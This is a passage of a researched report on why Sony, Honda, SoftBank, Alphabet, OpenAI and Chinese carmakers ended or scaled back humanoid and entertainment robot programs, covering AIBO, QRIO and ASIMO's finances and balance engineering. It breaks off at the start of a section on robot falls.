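# Why companies cancelled their humanoid robot programs, and what that says about AI timeline claims

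## What a corporate humanoid program is and what it means to cancel one

A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, with a torso, arms, and either legs or a wheeled base. Its makers intend it to work in places built for people, where stairs, door handles and tools already fit a human body. The Japanese carmaker Honda began humanoid research in 1986. The electronics maker Sony, the telecoms and investment group SoftBank, Google's parent company Alphabet and the AI company OpenAI followed, and Chinese carmakers did so more recently. All of them have since closed, sold or cut back at least one robot program, though Sony and OpenAI later started again.

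Entertainment robots are sold or shown for companionship, play or performance, not for physical work, and some of them are humanoids. *Entertainment Robot AIBO*, by Fujita, Kageyama and colleagues, recounts that Sony proposed "Robot Entertainment" as a new use for robotics and announced a four-legged prototype in 1997. The product, a puppy-sized robot dog called AIBO, went on sale in June 1999, and the 3,000 units set aside for Japan sold out in 20 minutes. Sony's two-legged prototype of 2000, the forerunner of its QRIO robot, had a human shape, but *A Small Biped Entertainment Robot* (Kuroki, Ishida and colleagues, 2002) described its purpose as entertaining people with its movement.

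### Who built them and why

In almost every case, a larger parent company paid for the robots with money from its other businesses, such as cars at Honda, televisions and game consoles at Sony, and mobile phone service at SoftBank. The parent companies wanted some mix of research results, publicity and a future product.

Honda began its humanoid project as research, alongside work on aircraft and automated driving, according to Honda's *P2, the origin of ASIMO, recognized globally as a milestone* (2026). The early machines were little more than legs. P2, which Honda showed in December 1996, had a torso and arms, weighed 210 kg and could climb stairs with its batteries and computers on board. ASIMO followed in November 2000 at 43 kg. Honda made it 120 cm tall so that it could reach light switches and doorknobs and work at a table (Honda, 2000).

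Publicity was also a purpose of these programs, and for some robots it was the main one. Sony had no plans to sell QRIO when it showed the 58 cm robot running in 2003, as AFP reported in *Sony unveils world's first 'running' robot QRIO* (2003). The company used it as a "corporate ambassador", including on a visit that Carnegie Mellon described in *Sony's Humanoid Robot "QRIO" Entertains Campus Community*. ASIMO had a similar role at Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo, where it gave 15,466 demonstrations over 20 years, according to Miraikan's *About the End of Demonstrations by Humanoid Robot ASIMO* (2022).

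Other companies wanted something to sell. SoftBank unveiled Pepper, a wheeled humanoid 121 cm tall, as a companion that could read emotions, and set its base price at 198,000 yen, under $2,000 (SoftBank, 2014). Google bought eight robotics companies in 2013 and put them under Andy Rubin, who had run its Android phone software. Rubin called the plan a "moon shot", and The Conversation's *Rise of the Google machines* identified manufacturing and logistics as the likely markets. Everyday Robots, a later Alphabet project, aimed to build a robot that could learn chores in homes and offices. Chinese carmakers could supply robots to their own factories.

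### What a useful humanoid needs

To be worth its cost, a humanoid robot needs balance, capable hands, perception and decision-making, and endurance. It can be excellent in one of these areas and very poor in another.

Balance is the most visible difficulty. Honda's first walking machine, E0, took 15 seconds over each step because it used static walking, in which the body's center of gravity always stays above the sole of the foot. Honda's *History of Robotics Development* explains that people use dynamic walking, in which the center of gravity moves outside the sole and the next step catches it. This is faster but much harder to control. Engineers often use the zero moment point, the point on the ground where the forces on a walking robot's foot produce no tipping moment. The foot stays flat while that point is inside the sole, and the robot starts to tip if it reaches the edge. Wheels avoid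 most of this difficulty, but the wheeled robot Pepper could not get over a step higher than 1.5 cm. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) reports that legged robots beat human records at 100, 400 and 1,500 meters at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, but the report is about the trouble such robots have getting into factories.

Hands are a separate problem. Dexterous manipulation means handling varied objects with fingers, including adjusting grip and force during the task. When a robot pours water into a paper cup, for example, the hand holding the cup has to tighten as the cup gets heavier, without crushing the paper. Later versions of ASIMO managed this with sensors in the fingertips. Separating two pieces of cloth is hard for a similar reason. Too much force distorts the fabric and too little fails to grip it, according to Xinhua's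 *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). The first ASIMO had 26 degrees of freedom, or separate directions in which its joints could move, with twelve in the legs and one in each hand.

Perception is finding out what is in front of the robot, and decision-making is choosing what to do about it. Most working robots need little of either, because engineers arrange the workplace around them and program every movement in advance. *Everyday Robots*, from Alphabet's experimental lab X, describes homes and offices as places where things change daily and people turn up unexpectedly. Industry executives quoted in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) said that humanoids still struggle when a task departs from the programmed routine.

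Developers can supply the missing judgment in two ways. They can use teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Honda's current "avatar" robots combine teleoperation with AI support. Developers can also use a general-purpose model, a large AI model that is trained on broad data such as text, images and code and can be used for many tasks. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that researchers have had surprisingly good results connecting one such model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, directly to robots.

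Endurance means working long enough, and reliably enough, to be worth the money. It depends on energy and wear. SoftBank promised about 12 hours of shop use from Pepper's battery, and the Walker S2, from the Chinese manufacturer UBTECH, swaps its own batteries so that it can keep going. Wear is usually measured by mean time between failures, the average number of working hours before a machine breaks down. TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026) reports that this was one of the indicators singled out by the chief executive of Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars. Demonstrations rarely last long enough to test it. According to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), eight robots from the Chinese company Agibot ran around the clock on a tablet production line from June 23 to 28, 2026, a run too short to reveal much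 about wear over months.

### Six kinds of cancellation

Reporters use "cancelled", "killed" and "shut down" to describe quite different things that happen to a company's robots. Here, "cancellation" covers six ways a program can end.

- Sales stopped: the company stops making the robot or takes it off the market. Sony said in July 2026 that it would stop selling its current aibo robot dog in Japan once stocks ran out, according to Kyodo News' *Sony to end sales of aibo dog robot in Japan* (2026).
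- Development stopped: the company ends work on new versions. Honda did this with ASIMO in 2018, while promising to continue research on humanoids under other names, as IEEE Spectrum reported in *Honda halts Asimo development in favor of more useful humanoid robots*.
- Team reassigned: the researchers stay and move to other groups. OpenAI did this with its robotics staff in 2026.
- Unit sold: another company buys the robot business. Alphabet agreed in June 2017 to sell Boston Dynamics, a maker of walking robots, to SoftBank, as Reuters reported in *SoftBank Will Buy 2 Robotics Businesses From Google Parent Alphabet* (2017).
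- Company insolvent: the maker runs out of money. A French judicial panel put Aldebaran, the company that developed Pepper with SoftBank, into receivership in June 2025, according to Demaitre (2025), in *Aldebaran, maker of Pepper and Nao robots, put in receivership*.
- Trial withdrawn: a customer takes the robots off the job it was testing them on. Chinese carmakers have moved away from putting humanoids on assembly lines and toward simpler tasks, according to An, Zhai and Ding (2026), in *China’s Automakers Scale Back Humanoid Robot Ambitions as Reality Bites*. This is a partial withdrawal, since the robots may stay in the plant with easier work.

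Whether a program is called cancelled often depends on who is describing it. Early in 2023 the press reported that Alphabet had shut down Everyday Robots. Morris (2023), in *Alphabet’s layoffs include robots that cleaned its cafeteria*, counted the project among the company's job cuts. X's own page lists the project as "graduated", with its technology now part of Google DeepMind's robotics work. A company statement quoted in Slashdot's *Google Parent Alphabet Shuts Down Yet Another Robot Project* (2023) is consistent with both accounts, since it said that some of the technology and part of the team would move to other Google robotics groups. "Team reassigned" is therefore accurate for only some of the staff.

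A single robot program can also have several possible end dates. Pepper's could be 2020, 2022 or 2025. SoftBank halted assembly of the robot in August 2020 and told Fortune (2021) that it might resume, but people inside the business told Reuters that restarting would be costly (Nussey, *SoftBank shrinks robotics business, stops Pepper production*). In 2022 SoftBank sold its European robotics arm, the former Aldebaran, to the German company United Robotics Group. The arm became insolvent in 2025, and that July Maxvision, a Chinese security-technology company, bought the rights to Pepper and to Aldebaran's smaller robot Nao, according to The Robot Report's *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran, including Nao and Pepper* (2025).

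### The main programs

In the table, "by" marks a date when a program was already under way but may have been older.

| Program | Company | Start | First public showing | Ending | Kind of ending | What became of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBO | Sony | By 1997 | 1997 (prototype) | Production ended March 2006; revival in 2018; end of Japanese sales announced July 2026 | Sales stopped, twice | Recognition research continued at Sony; the new aibo remains on sale in the US |
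| QRIO | Sony | By 2000 | November 2000, as the prototype SDR-3X | January 2006 | Development stopped | As for AIBO |
| ASIMO | Honda | 1986 | December 1996 (P2); November 2000 (ASIMO) | 2018; last museum shows March 2022 | Development stopped | Hand research went into avatar robots, walking research into a disaster-response prototype |
| Pepper | SoftBank and Aldebaran | By 2014 | June 2014 | 2020, 2022, 2025 | Sales stopped, then unit sold, then company insolvent | Maxvision owns it |
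| Google's robot companies | Google, later Alphabet | 2013 | 2013 (Schaft's contest win) | Boston Dynamics 2017; Schaft 2018 | Unit sold; development stopped | Boston Dynamics went to SoftBank, then Hyundai |
| Everyday Robots | Alphabet | By 2019 | 2019 | January 2023 | Team reassigned, in part | Google DeepMind uses the hardware and findings |
| First robotics team | OpenAI | Before 2020 | By 2019 (a robot hand with a Rubik's Cube) | 2020 | Development stopped | OpenAI turned to language models |
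| Second robotics team | OpenAI | 2024 | None yet | By November 2026 | Team reassigned | Robot research joined the main research group |
| Car-factory trials | Chinese carmakers | By early 2026 | By early 2026 | Cutbacks reported November 2026 | Trial withdrawn, in part | Robots move to simpler tasks |

Some of these machines were not humanoids. AIBO had four legs, and the Everyday Robots prototypes had one arm on a wheeled base. This report includes them because the same kind of parent company funded them to work in the same places, homes and offices.

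Schaft, a spin-off from the University of Tokyo, won a 2013 robotics contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA. SoftBank agreed to buy Schaft along with Boston Dynamics but backed out, and Alphabet closed Schaft, as VentureBeat reported in *Alphabet shuts down Schaft robotics team*.

OpenAI disbanded a robotics team in both 2020 and 2026, but it gave up the goal only the first time. In 2020 it left robotics for fields where data was easier to get. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* reports that cofounder Wojciech Zaremba later revealed the decision on a podcast. Sony's 2006 decision fell between the two. It ended product research on AIBO and QRIO but kept the underlying work on visual and sound recognition, according to the company statement reprinted in Gizmodo's *Sony Confirms Robot Shutdown, QUALIA Axed?*.

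### Three kinds of timeline claim

A timeline claim is a public statement that a named capability or product will exist by a stated date.

The easiest kind to check is a product date, in which a company names something it will sell, deploy or show. In June 2014 SoftBank announced that Pepper would go on sale in February 2015. The first 1,000 units of the general sale came on 20 June 2015, according to SoftBank (2015). The delay can be written as a slippage factor:

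slippage factor = (time from the claim to the actual or latest promised date) ÷ (time from the claim to the date first promised)

A factor of 1 means the product arrived on time. Pepper took 380 days against a promise of 241 to 268, depending on the day in February, so its factor was between 1.4 and 1.6. Other product dates have not yet arrived. Gasgoo's *Beyond the Wheel, the Iron Men Set Out* reports that the carmaker GAC aims to mass-produce humanoids by 2027 and that its rival Changan wants its own in production by 2028. Xiaomi's chief executive spoke in March 2026 of "large numbers" of robots in its plants within five years, but gave no figure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is targeting 2027 for the first public demonstration of a humanoid, which a company can hold long before it has anything to sell.

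A research estimate is a scientist's or engineer's judgment of how long a capability will take, not tied to a product. Takahide Yoshiike, a chief engineer at Honda, said in an article first published in 2022 that robots able to move autonomously like people, and among them, would take another 10 to 20 years or longer. Toshi Doi, who ran the Sony laboratory behind AIBO, was bolder. He predicted in November 2000 that most entertainment robots would be humanoids in about five years, as CBS News reported in *Soccer-Playing Humanoid*.

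A forecast of AI in general predicts when AI systems will reach a broad level of ability, whoever builds them. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Whether physical work counts depends on the forecaster's definition.

### The programs that did not end

Forecasters could estimate how a new humanoid program will turn out from a set of past cases, called a reference class. The table above would make a bad one on its own because it includes only programs that ended or shrank. Without a count of the programs that carried on, nobody can work out a failure rate.

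Many humanoid programs have survived. In November 2025 China's economic planning agency said the country had more than 150 humanoid robot companies, but warned that repetitive, low-quality products might flood the market (Caixin Global, *Tech Brief (Nov. 28)*, 2025). In May 2026 UBTECH's robots were working in Nio, BYD and Geely plants, at roughly half of human output according to an estimate in CleanTechnica (2026). In July Xiaomi reported that its humanoids had a 98% success rate at a station that fits self-tapping nuts, one percentage point below human workers (Gasgoo, *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars*, 2026).

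Evidence from the surviving programs also calls for some caution. Xiaomi evaluated its own robots, and many of the 150 companies are startups that have hardly had time to fail. The two groups can also overlap. Boston Dynamics is in the table because Alphabet sold it, but it is still building robots under Hyundai.

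## Money from the parent company: Sony's AIBO and QRIO

Boston Dynamics kept building robots after Alphabet sold it because its new owners paid for the work, but Sony's robots had no funder besides Sony. On 26 January 2006, Sony announced that it would stop making AIBO, its robot dog, and stop developing QRIO, its small humanoid. Both robots worked and the public liked them, so Sony ended them mostly for business reasons rather than engineering ones.

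### A robot dog with 150,000 buyers

The first AIBO cost 250,000 yen, according to *Remembering AIBO*, an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com. It had no practical use. By the end of its run, AIBO had a touch sensor on its head, stereo microphones, a color camera and a distance detector for avoiding obstacles. It responded to its name and more than 50 spoken commands, and Sony designed its character to develop over time, according to *Sony to stop producing AIBO, the robot dog* (2006), a United Press International report. The columnist Peter Griffin recalled in The New Zealand Herald that the last model could ask for food in 15 languages and stand on one paw. That model cost about $1,700, according to Mail & Guardian's *Sobering Sony puts robodog to sleep* (2006).

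Many owners dressed up their AIBOs, made them dance and met other owners to show them off, whereas Sony's engineers had expected buyers to admire the technology.

By January 2006 Sony had sold more than 150,000 AIBOs. Reports from that year treat the figure as the worldwide total, though Reuters later gave it as the total for Japan alone. No other big company did as well with a robot of this kind. Kusuda (2002), in *The humanoid robot scene in Japan*, noted that pet robots were the only part of the country's robot craze to have become a significant business. Bartneck (2021), in *Why Do All Social Robots Fail In The Market*, listed NEC, Mitsubishi and Bosch among the companies that had failed to turn a social robot into a consumer product, and thought AIBO was probably the only exception.

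For Sony, though, 150,000 robots was a tiny business. Even if every AIBO had sold at the launch price, they would have brought in 37.5 billion yen over six and a half years. Sony expected sales of 7.25 trillion yen in the year to March 2006, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Sony to cut 10,000 jobs* (2005). AIBO's total would have been about half of one percent of that year's sales.

It is less clear whether AIBO made a profit. The Skinny's *Who killed AIBO the robotic dog?* concludes that it never became commercially viable, and The Japan Times' *Robot development takes a homeward turn* (2008) attributes Sony's exit from robotics to worries about profitability. Both are journalists' judgments, and Sony gave no figure in its announcement for what the robots earned or lost.

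### A humanoid that was never for sale

When Sony showed QRIO's forerunner in 2000, Toshitada Doi, the head of its robot laboratory, highlighted the actuators his engineers had built, IT World Canada's *Sony unveils humanoid robot prototype* reports. Each one combined a motor, a gearbox and their control circuits in a package small enough to fit inside a joint. An industrial robot has plenty of room for these parts, but a robot the height of a toddler does not.

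The finished QRIO weighed 7.3 kg. It could run, meaning both feet left the ground, at 23 cm per second, much slower than a person walks. Mobility Management's *Sony Halts Robot Production* (2006) reports that it could also brace itself during a fall, get back up, climb steps, recognize faces and voices, and hold a limited conversation.

Sony never put QRIO on the market, and the robot's limits suggest why a buyer might have hesitated. Its battery lasted about an hour, and even the last version could carry no more than 120 grams, less than most apples weigh, according to Sonny Dreams' fan history, *Sony Dream Robot and Qrio*. Sony's announcement did not include what QRIO cost to develop or build, but its custom actuators cannot have been cheap. *Stories of QRIO and PINO, and beyond* (Fujita, Kawanami and colleagues, 2024), a retrospective co-written by several of QRIO's makers, compares it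 with PINO, a Japanese humanoid of about the same size and date whose builders used inexpensive off-the-shelf parts and published the design.

QRIO did get one long trial with people. *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center* (Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan, 2007) describes how the robot spent more than five months in a classroom at the University of California, San Diego. Nursery World's *Research* reports that twelve children aged 18 to 24 months took part. According to The Financial Express' *Why a child befriends his robot* (2007), the 45 sessions lasted 50 minutes on average and ended when the battery ran low and QRIO lay down to "sleep".

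For the first 27 sessions, QRIO used its full range of behavior, and the quality of its interaction with the children rose steadily. The researchers then made it behave predictably for 15 sessions, and the quality quickly fell. When they restored the full range for the last three sessions, the quality recovered. By then the children were treating QRIO more like another child than like a toy.

The recovery at the end is the most useful part of the result, because bringing back the robot's old behavior should not have helped much if the children had simply grown tired of it. The team concluded that robots were "surprisingly close to achieving autonomous bonding and socialization" with toddlers. That claim is stronger than the evidence. The trial covered a single classroom, Tanaka worked for Sony, and, according to Scientific American, a person could also send QRIO commands during the sessions.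 The researchers also did not ask whether a nursery would pay for such a robot. Sony had already stopped developing QRIO when their paper came out.

### From the September plan to the January announcement

Sony's main problem was television. In the late 1990s it led the market with bulky cathode-ray tube sets, but it was slow to switch to flat screens, and Matsushita (the maker of Panasonic), Sharp and Samsung overtook it. By September 2005 its shares had lost two thirds of their value in five years, according to a BBC report quoted in *10,000 Job Losses at Sony* (Goldstein, 2005).

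Howard Stringer became chief executive that year, the first foreigner in the job, and presented a three-year recovery plan on 22 September. Mail & Guardian's *Sony announces massive job cuts* (2005) reports that Sony would cut 10,000 jobs, sell or close 11 of its 65 factories and reduce costs by 200 billion yen. Sony now forecast a net loss of 10 billion yen for the year instead of a 10 billion yen profit, mostly because of the cost of the restructuring.

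For the robots, the important part of Sony's plan was its promise to shed or shrink 15 unprofitable businesses. Audioholics noted that Sony did not name them at the time. Mail & Guardian's *Sony slides as market gives thumbs-down to revamp* (2005) reported that Sony's shares fell by as much as 4.8% when trading resumed and that analysts worried the plan was not radical enough. This gave Sony's managers a reason to make their next cuts visible.

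Sony announced the robots' cancellation with its quarterly results on 26 January 2006. The blog post *Say It Aint So! Sony to Kill Qrio and Aibo?* (wcox, 2006) quotes the relevant passage of the results statement. Development of new AIBO products had "already ceased", and production would stop by the end of the fiscal year in March. Sony would continue after-sales support and use the AI research from both robots in its other consumer electronics. Griffin counted AIBO among the 15 businesses in Stringer's plan, along with Qualia, a line of very expensive audio and video equipment.

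The decision seems to have surprised some people close to the robots. Sonny Dreams records that Sony had announced a new QRIO, with more flexible arms and a pressure sensor in the palm, on 23 January, three days earlier. AIBO had also become a standard research machine, and all the teams in the four-legged league of RoboCup, an international robot soccer contest, played with AIBOs. According to emails to those teams, posted by Bowdoin College, the 2006 contest would go ahead and Sony would repair the dogs for about seven more years. Sony's AIBO representative wrote to them, "Personally it is very sad to stop AIBO production".

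Sony was not short of money that day. The transcript of its results call, Statementdog's *索尼 (SONY) 2005 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2006), gives record quarterly sales of 2,367.6 billion yen and net income of 168.9 billion yen. Operating profit in electronics had risen 56%. Sony claimed that its flat-screen Bravia televisions had the largest share of the world market by value, although it was still losing money on tube sets. It raised its forecast for the year and now expected to avoid what would have been its first annual loss in 11 years, according to Sony Insider. Analysts on the call asked about televisions, the PlayStation 3, cameras, Walkmans and animated films, but nobody mentioned the robots.

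Sony's shares jumped 14.2% the next day to 5,800 yen, about 50% higher than after the September plan. The strong results explain most of the jump. Still, Mitsuhiro Osawa, an analyst at Mizuho Investors Securities, thought the cuts had helped persuade investors that Sony was serious about restructuring. Kazumasa Hirose of Tokai Tokyo Research Centre told AFP that there was "no room" for businesses unlikely to make a profit soon. He also suspected that employees were asking why Sony still kept robots while it closed factories and cut jobs. If he was right, the robots were vulnerable because they were conspicuous, and their low cost did little to protect them.

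### Lost nerve or lost focus

Doi saw the decision as a sign that Sony was giving up the risk-taking that had made it successful. He held a mock funeral for AIBO, which about 100 Sony employees attended, according to The Skinny. His career gave the complaint some weight. Before he turned to robots, he had co-invented the compact disc, in Sony's partnership with Philips, and developed a successful computer workstation, according to his biography in ACM SIGMOBILE's *MobiHoc 2004* (2004). Sony had backed him on the compact disc and might reasonably have backed him again.

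Some former executives later described Sony in similar terms. Financial Mirror's *Sony stumbles* quotes one who said that "all the misfits" had left. It also describes the Airboard, a portable screen with video and touch typing that Sony launched in 2000, a decade before Apple's iPad, and did not stick with. But people who have left a company are not neutral judges of it, and the Airboard shows at most that Sony could miss a good product, which doesn't mean AIBO was one.

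Griffin saw the robots as part of what had gone wrong at Sony, and thought AIBO represented its "fascination with product lines that weren't going anywhere". While Sony's marketing staff brought the robot dog out at trade fairs, the company missed the move to flat screens, lost the music-player market to Apple and misjudged music downloads. Osawa admired the robots as a symbol of the brand but also welcomed the change, saying of Sony's managers, "They are returning to a realistic approach".

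Both accounts have problems. Sony was still taking risks in 2006, when it was spending heavily on the PlayStation 3, which combined a new processor with Blu-ray, a disc format still competing with a rival. It had given up risks far from its main products. As for Griffin's account, AIBO was too small to have caused the trouble in televisions, and ending it did not fix that trouble. In April 2012, six years after the robots had gone, Sony faced a record annual loss of $6.4 billion. Its new chief executive, Kazuo Hirai, announced another 10,000 job cuts and promised to reduce the fixed costs of the television business by 60%, according to DW's *Sony outlines survival strategy* (2012). The robots may have taken up managers' attention, which is harder to measure than money, but nobody has shown how much.

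### aibo's return and second ending

Hirai also brought the dog back. Sony announced a new aibo on 1 November 2017, a day after forecasting the highest annual profit in its history, according to Fortune's *Sony Is Bringing Back Its Robot Dog a Decade After Retiring It* (2017). Sales began in Japan in January 2018 at 198,000 yen, the same base price SoftBank had set for Pepper. The new dog had smoother joints, screens for eyes and a personality that developed with the help of cloud computing.

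Hirai said he had asked his engineers a year and a half earlier to develop the new aibo. "It was a difficult decision to stop the project in 2006," he told reporters, but work on AI and robotics had continued. The research Sony kept in 2006 may have made the revival easier. Sony aimed to sell at least as many of the new robots as it had of the original, and set no deadline. It sold 20,000 in the first six months, according to La Télé's *Sony met fin à la vente du chien robot aibo au Japon* (2026), roughly twice the average pace of the first AIBO. Sony has not disclosed a total since.

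Sony announced on 25 June 2026 that it would end Japanese sales of Aibo (The Straits Times, *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan*, 2026). It attributed the decision to a "review" of its future business services. It promised to keep repairing the dogs and to go on marketing them in the United States, where they cost more than $3,000. By 27 November, however, the Associated Press was reporting that the robots had sold out and that Sony no longer made them (ABC News, *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship*, 2026), so American sales may also have ended or be close to ending.

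Sony may release a successor to aibo. Its June notice promised new products and services, according to 钛媒体's *索尼宣布在日本停售人工智能机器狗aibo ERS-1000*. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) wrote in *aibo告別日本市場！Sony停止機器狗銷售 背後瞄準「實體AI」新戰場* that a new robot dog was already in development, but that article reads like an advertisement. Sony did not immediately answer when AFP asked in June about a next generation.

### Did the robots follow the profits?

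Two of Hirai's decisions are the best evidence that Sony's finances affected its robot programs. He cut 10,000 jobs in a year of record losses, and he revived the robot dog when profits were heading for a record. But if money were the whole explanation, Sony should also have cut its robots in other bad years and kept them in good ones.

| Date | Sony's finances | What Sony did with its robots | Does it fit? |
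|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | Quarterly profit down 25%; 20,000 job cuts | Kept both | No |
| January 2006 | Loss forecast in September, then a record quarter | Ended AIBO production and QRIO development | Partly |
| April 2012 | Record annual loss | Had no robot dog, and did not revive it | Yes |
| November 2017 | Highest profit forecast in its history | Announced the new aibo | Yes |
| June 2026 | Continuing businesses profitable | Announced the end of Japanese sales | No |

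The 2003 cuts were twice as large as Stringer's. Stereophile's *More Cutbacks at Sony* reports that Sony planned to cut about 13% of its workforce over three years. Yet AIBO stayed on sale and QRIO made its first public run that December. One difference is that the 2003 plan targeted jobs and overlapping administration, while Stringer's required managers to choose 15 businesses to drop or shrink, which is harder for a small robot business to survive.

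The January 2006 announcement makes sense only if Sony had made the decision well before then. It probably had, because it had already stopped developing new AIBO products, and its restructuring dated from September 2005, when it expected a loss. The good news that winter came too late to save the robots, or perhaps nobody at Sony saw it as a reason to reconsider.

The 2026 case fits worst, because Sony did not need to save money on a robot dog. It reported a loss of $6.55 billion for its fiscal third quarter, according to AP (2026), but the loss came from discontinued operations, meaning businesses that a company has sold or separated from itself. Without them, Sony earned 41 cents a share, or roughly $2.5 billion.

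Other explanations for the 2026 decision are at least as plausible. The model was eight years old, and Sony may have been clearing the way for a new one. Demand may also have faded after the first rush, but Sony has not published the sales figures that would show whether it did. The 2017 revival could also have had another cause. Sony then saw AI as a future source of growth and had invested in an American AI startup, so it might have brought the dog back even if profits had been ordinary.

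Sony's record only partly supports the idea that robot budgets rise and fall with profits. Sony revived its robot dog only when it could easily afford to, but a bad year alone was not enough to end it. Both times Sony stopped selling the dog, it was reviewing its product lines. Stringer's review began while Sony was forecasting a loss, so money probably played a part in ending AIBO in 2006, but it does little to explain the 2026 decision. Two cases at one company are thin evidence for a rule, but they suggest that someone trying to predict the fate of a showcase robot should watch for a new chief executive or a review of product lines as well as a fall in profits.

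## Walking, falling and autonomy: Honda's ASIMO

Honda stopped developing its humanoid robot ASIMO in 2018, having never put it on sale. It had not had the kind of bad year that came before Sony's cuts. As of April 2014, the carmaker had not made an annual loss in at least five decades, according to Claims Journal's *Honda Robot’s Advanced Technology Tapped for Driverless Cars* (2014). ASIMO could walk, run and climb stairs, but Honda could not promise that it would never fall on someone, and people had to plan most of what it did in advance.

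### From a pair of legs to ASIMO

Honda began the research in 1986 because it wanted a consumer robot to be its next product after the car, according to Yoshino's *Development of Humanoid Robot* (2000). Its engineers first planned a wheeled robot with two arms and a video camera. Hirai, a Honda research director, explained in *The Honda humanoid robot* (1999) that they gave up this plan because a home robot would have to get around furniture and climb stairs. The engineers judged that two legs were best for that. They started with walking because they expected it to be the hardest part.

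Masato Hirose, who joined Honda that year, found no earlier research to build on and began by measuring how people walk, according to *Autonomous Walking Humanoid that Astonished the World* (2014). The team also studied what happened when a joint could not move. People with fixed ankles found it hard to stand still with their eyes closed, and people with fixed knees could not use stairs. Toes made little difference, so Honda's robots had hips, knees and ankles but no toe joints. By 1993 the robot legs could walk at 4.7 km/h, a normal human pace.

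P2, the robot that Honda showed in 1996, used ordinary motors, gears and sensors. *Honda's P2, First Bipedal Robot, 1996*, a proposal on the IEEE Milestones Wiki for an engineering award that P2 received in April 2026, attributes the robot's success to patience. Honda kept the same basic leg through successive prototypes and refined the gears, motors and thickness of the parts each time. A university laboratory could not easily have done this, because it has to publish something new.

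P2 was still far from a household machine. Hirai reported that it used 2,750 watts when walking and could operate for only 15 minutes on a 20 kg battery. It also had 650 wires between its computer and its joints, and the wire connections often failed. In P3, the 1997 model, Honda put small computers in the arms and legs, which cut the number of wires to 30 and the power use to 786 watts. ASIMO, in 2000, weighed about a fifth as much as P2.

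The last major version of ASIMO came in November 2011. It was 130 cm tall, weighed 48 kg, had 57 degrees of freedom and could run at 9 km/h and hop on one leg, according to Honda (2011).

### Cost, rent and numbers

Honda has not published the program's cost. Claims Journal conservatively estimated it at "hundreds of millions of dollars" over three decades. Koji Endo, an analyst in Tokyo, estimated that robots took about 1% of Honda's research budget, or roughly $50 million a year.

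ASIMO's rental prices are better documented. Honda offered the robot for hire in 2001, and Digital Journal's *‘Asimo’ Robot Becomes More Human-Like* reported that a day at an event cost 2 million yen and a year's contract 20 million yen, then about $166,000. Honda chose three long-term clients from 40 offers, including IBM Japan, which wanted a receptionist. Miraikan, the Tokyo science museum, also paid 20 million yen a year, a Honda spokesman told Computerworld. Three contracts at that price would have brought in about $500,000 a year, or 1% of Endo's later estimate of the yearly cost. Honda also earned money from event hire, but it would have needed around 3,000 event days a year to cover the rest.

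Computer History Museum's *Asimo* puts the number of ASIMOs built at about 100, while Torque News reported, citing Honda, that only 20 existed. Both could be right if Honda had retired most of the older robots. Time described them as "selling at just under $1 million apiece", but Honda did not sell them. Torque News gives almost the same figure as an estimate of what each one cost.

### How ASIMO kept its balance

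ASIMO belongs to a family of robots that balance by controlling the zero moment point, which has to stay inside the sole of the foot. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, derives a simple formula for it. The formula applies when the robot's center of mass stays at a constant height and its body does not rotate:

x_zmp = x_c − (z_c ÷ g) × a_c

Here x_zmp is the position of the zero moment point along the floor, x_c is the horizontal position of the center of mass, z_c is its height, a_c is its horizontal acceleration and g is gravity, 9.8 m/s². When the robot stands still, a_c is zero and the zero moment point is directly below the center of mass. When the robot speeds up, the point moves back toward the heel. When it brakes, a_c is negative and the point moves forward toward the toes. It cannot move past the toes, because the ground can push up only where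 the foot touches it.

Suppose a robot's center of mass is 0.7 m high and its foot extends 0.1 m ahead of that point. The zero moment point reaches the toes when (0.7 ÷ 9.8) × deceleration = 0.1, which gives a deceleration of 1.4 m/s², about one seventh of gravity. If the robot brakes harder than that, it tips forward over its toes unless it puts the other foot down in front.

This limit is easy to respect on a floor that the engineers know. They can use the formula in reverse, choosing the footprints, drawing a path for the zero moment point that stays inside them, calculating how the center of mass must move to produce that path, and then working out the angle of every joint. Tedrake traces this sequence to walkers like ASIMO. P2's legs were so precise that it could walk on flat floors by following planned movements alone, with no correction from its sensors. ASIMO also predicted its own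 next move, so it could shift its weight before a turn and change direction smoothly.

Real floors have bumps, and then the ground pushes back at a different point from the one in the plan. Hirai gives the resulting tipping moment as the distance between the two points multiplied by the vertical force. For a 48 kg robot, an error of 2 cm produces a little over 9 newton-meters. Honda used three corrections, which it modeled on what people do when they stumble:

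- The foot presses down at the toes or heel to push the body back upright. This can only work up to the edge of the sole.
- If that is not enough, the upper body accelerates in the direction of the fall. The effect is the one that throws a standing passenger backward when a train speeds up.
- The next step becomes longer, so that the feet catch up with the body.

A hard push can use up this margin almost at once. By the same balance of moments, the example robot, at 48 kg, could stand firm against a steady push of only about 67 newtons at the height of its center of mass, roughly the weight of a 7 kg bag. After a short shove, the important quantity is how fast the body is moving. Pratt, Carff and colleagues, in *Capture Point* (2006), calculated where a robot has to put its foot to come to a complete stop:

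distance ahead of the center of mass = speed × √(z_c ÷ g)

With the center of mass at 0.7 m, the square root is about 0.27 seconds. A shove that leaves the robot moving at 0.37 m/s therefore puts the stopping point at the tip of its toes. At 1 m/s the stopping point is 27 cm ahead, and the robot has to get a foot there before it has fallen too far. If its leg cannot reach, it needs several steps and may not be able to stop at all. Swinging the arms or bending the trunk helps somewhat. The paper's team, which included a researcher from the Honda Research Institute, wrote that nobody yet had a principled method for deciding when and where to step.

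Honda improved ASIMO's ability to recover its balance. The 2011 version could change mid-step where its foot would land. Takahide Yoshiike, the engineer who had worked on its legs, told Honda's magazine that it could bump into a person, adjust and keep walking, but he did not think this was enough.

### What a fall could do

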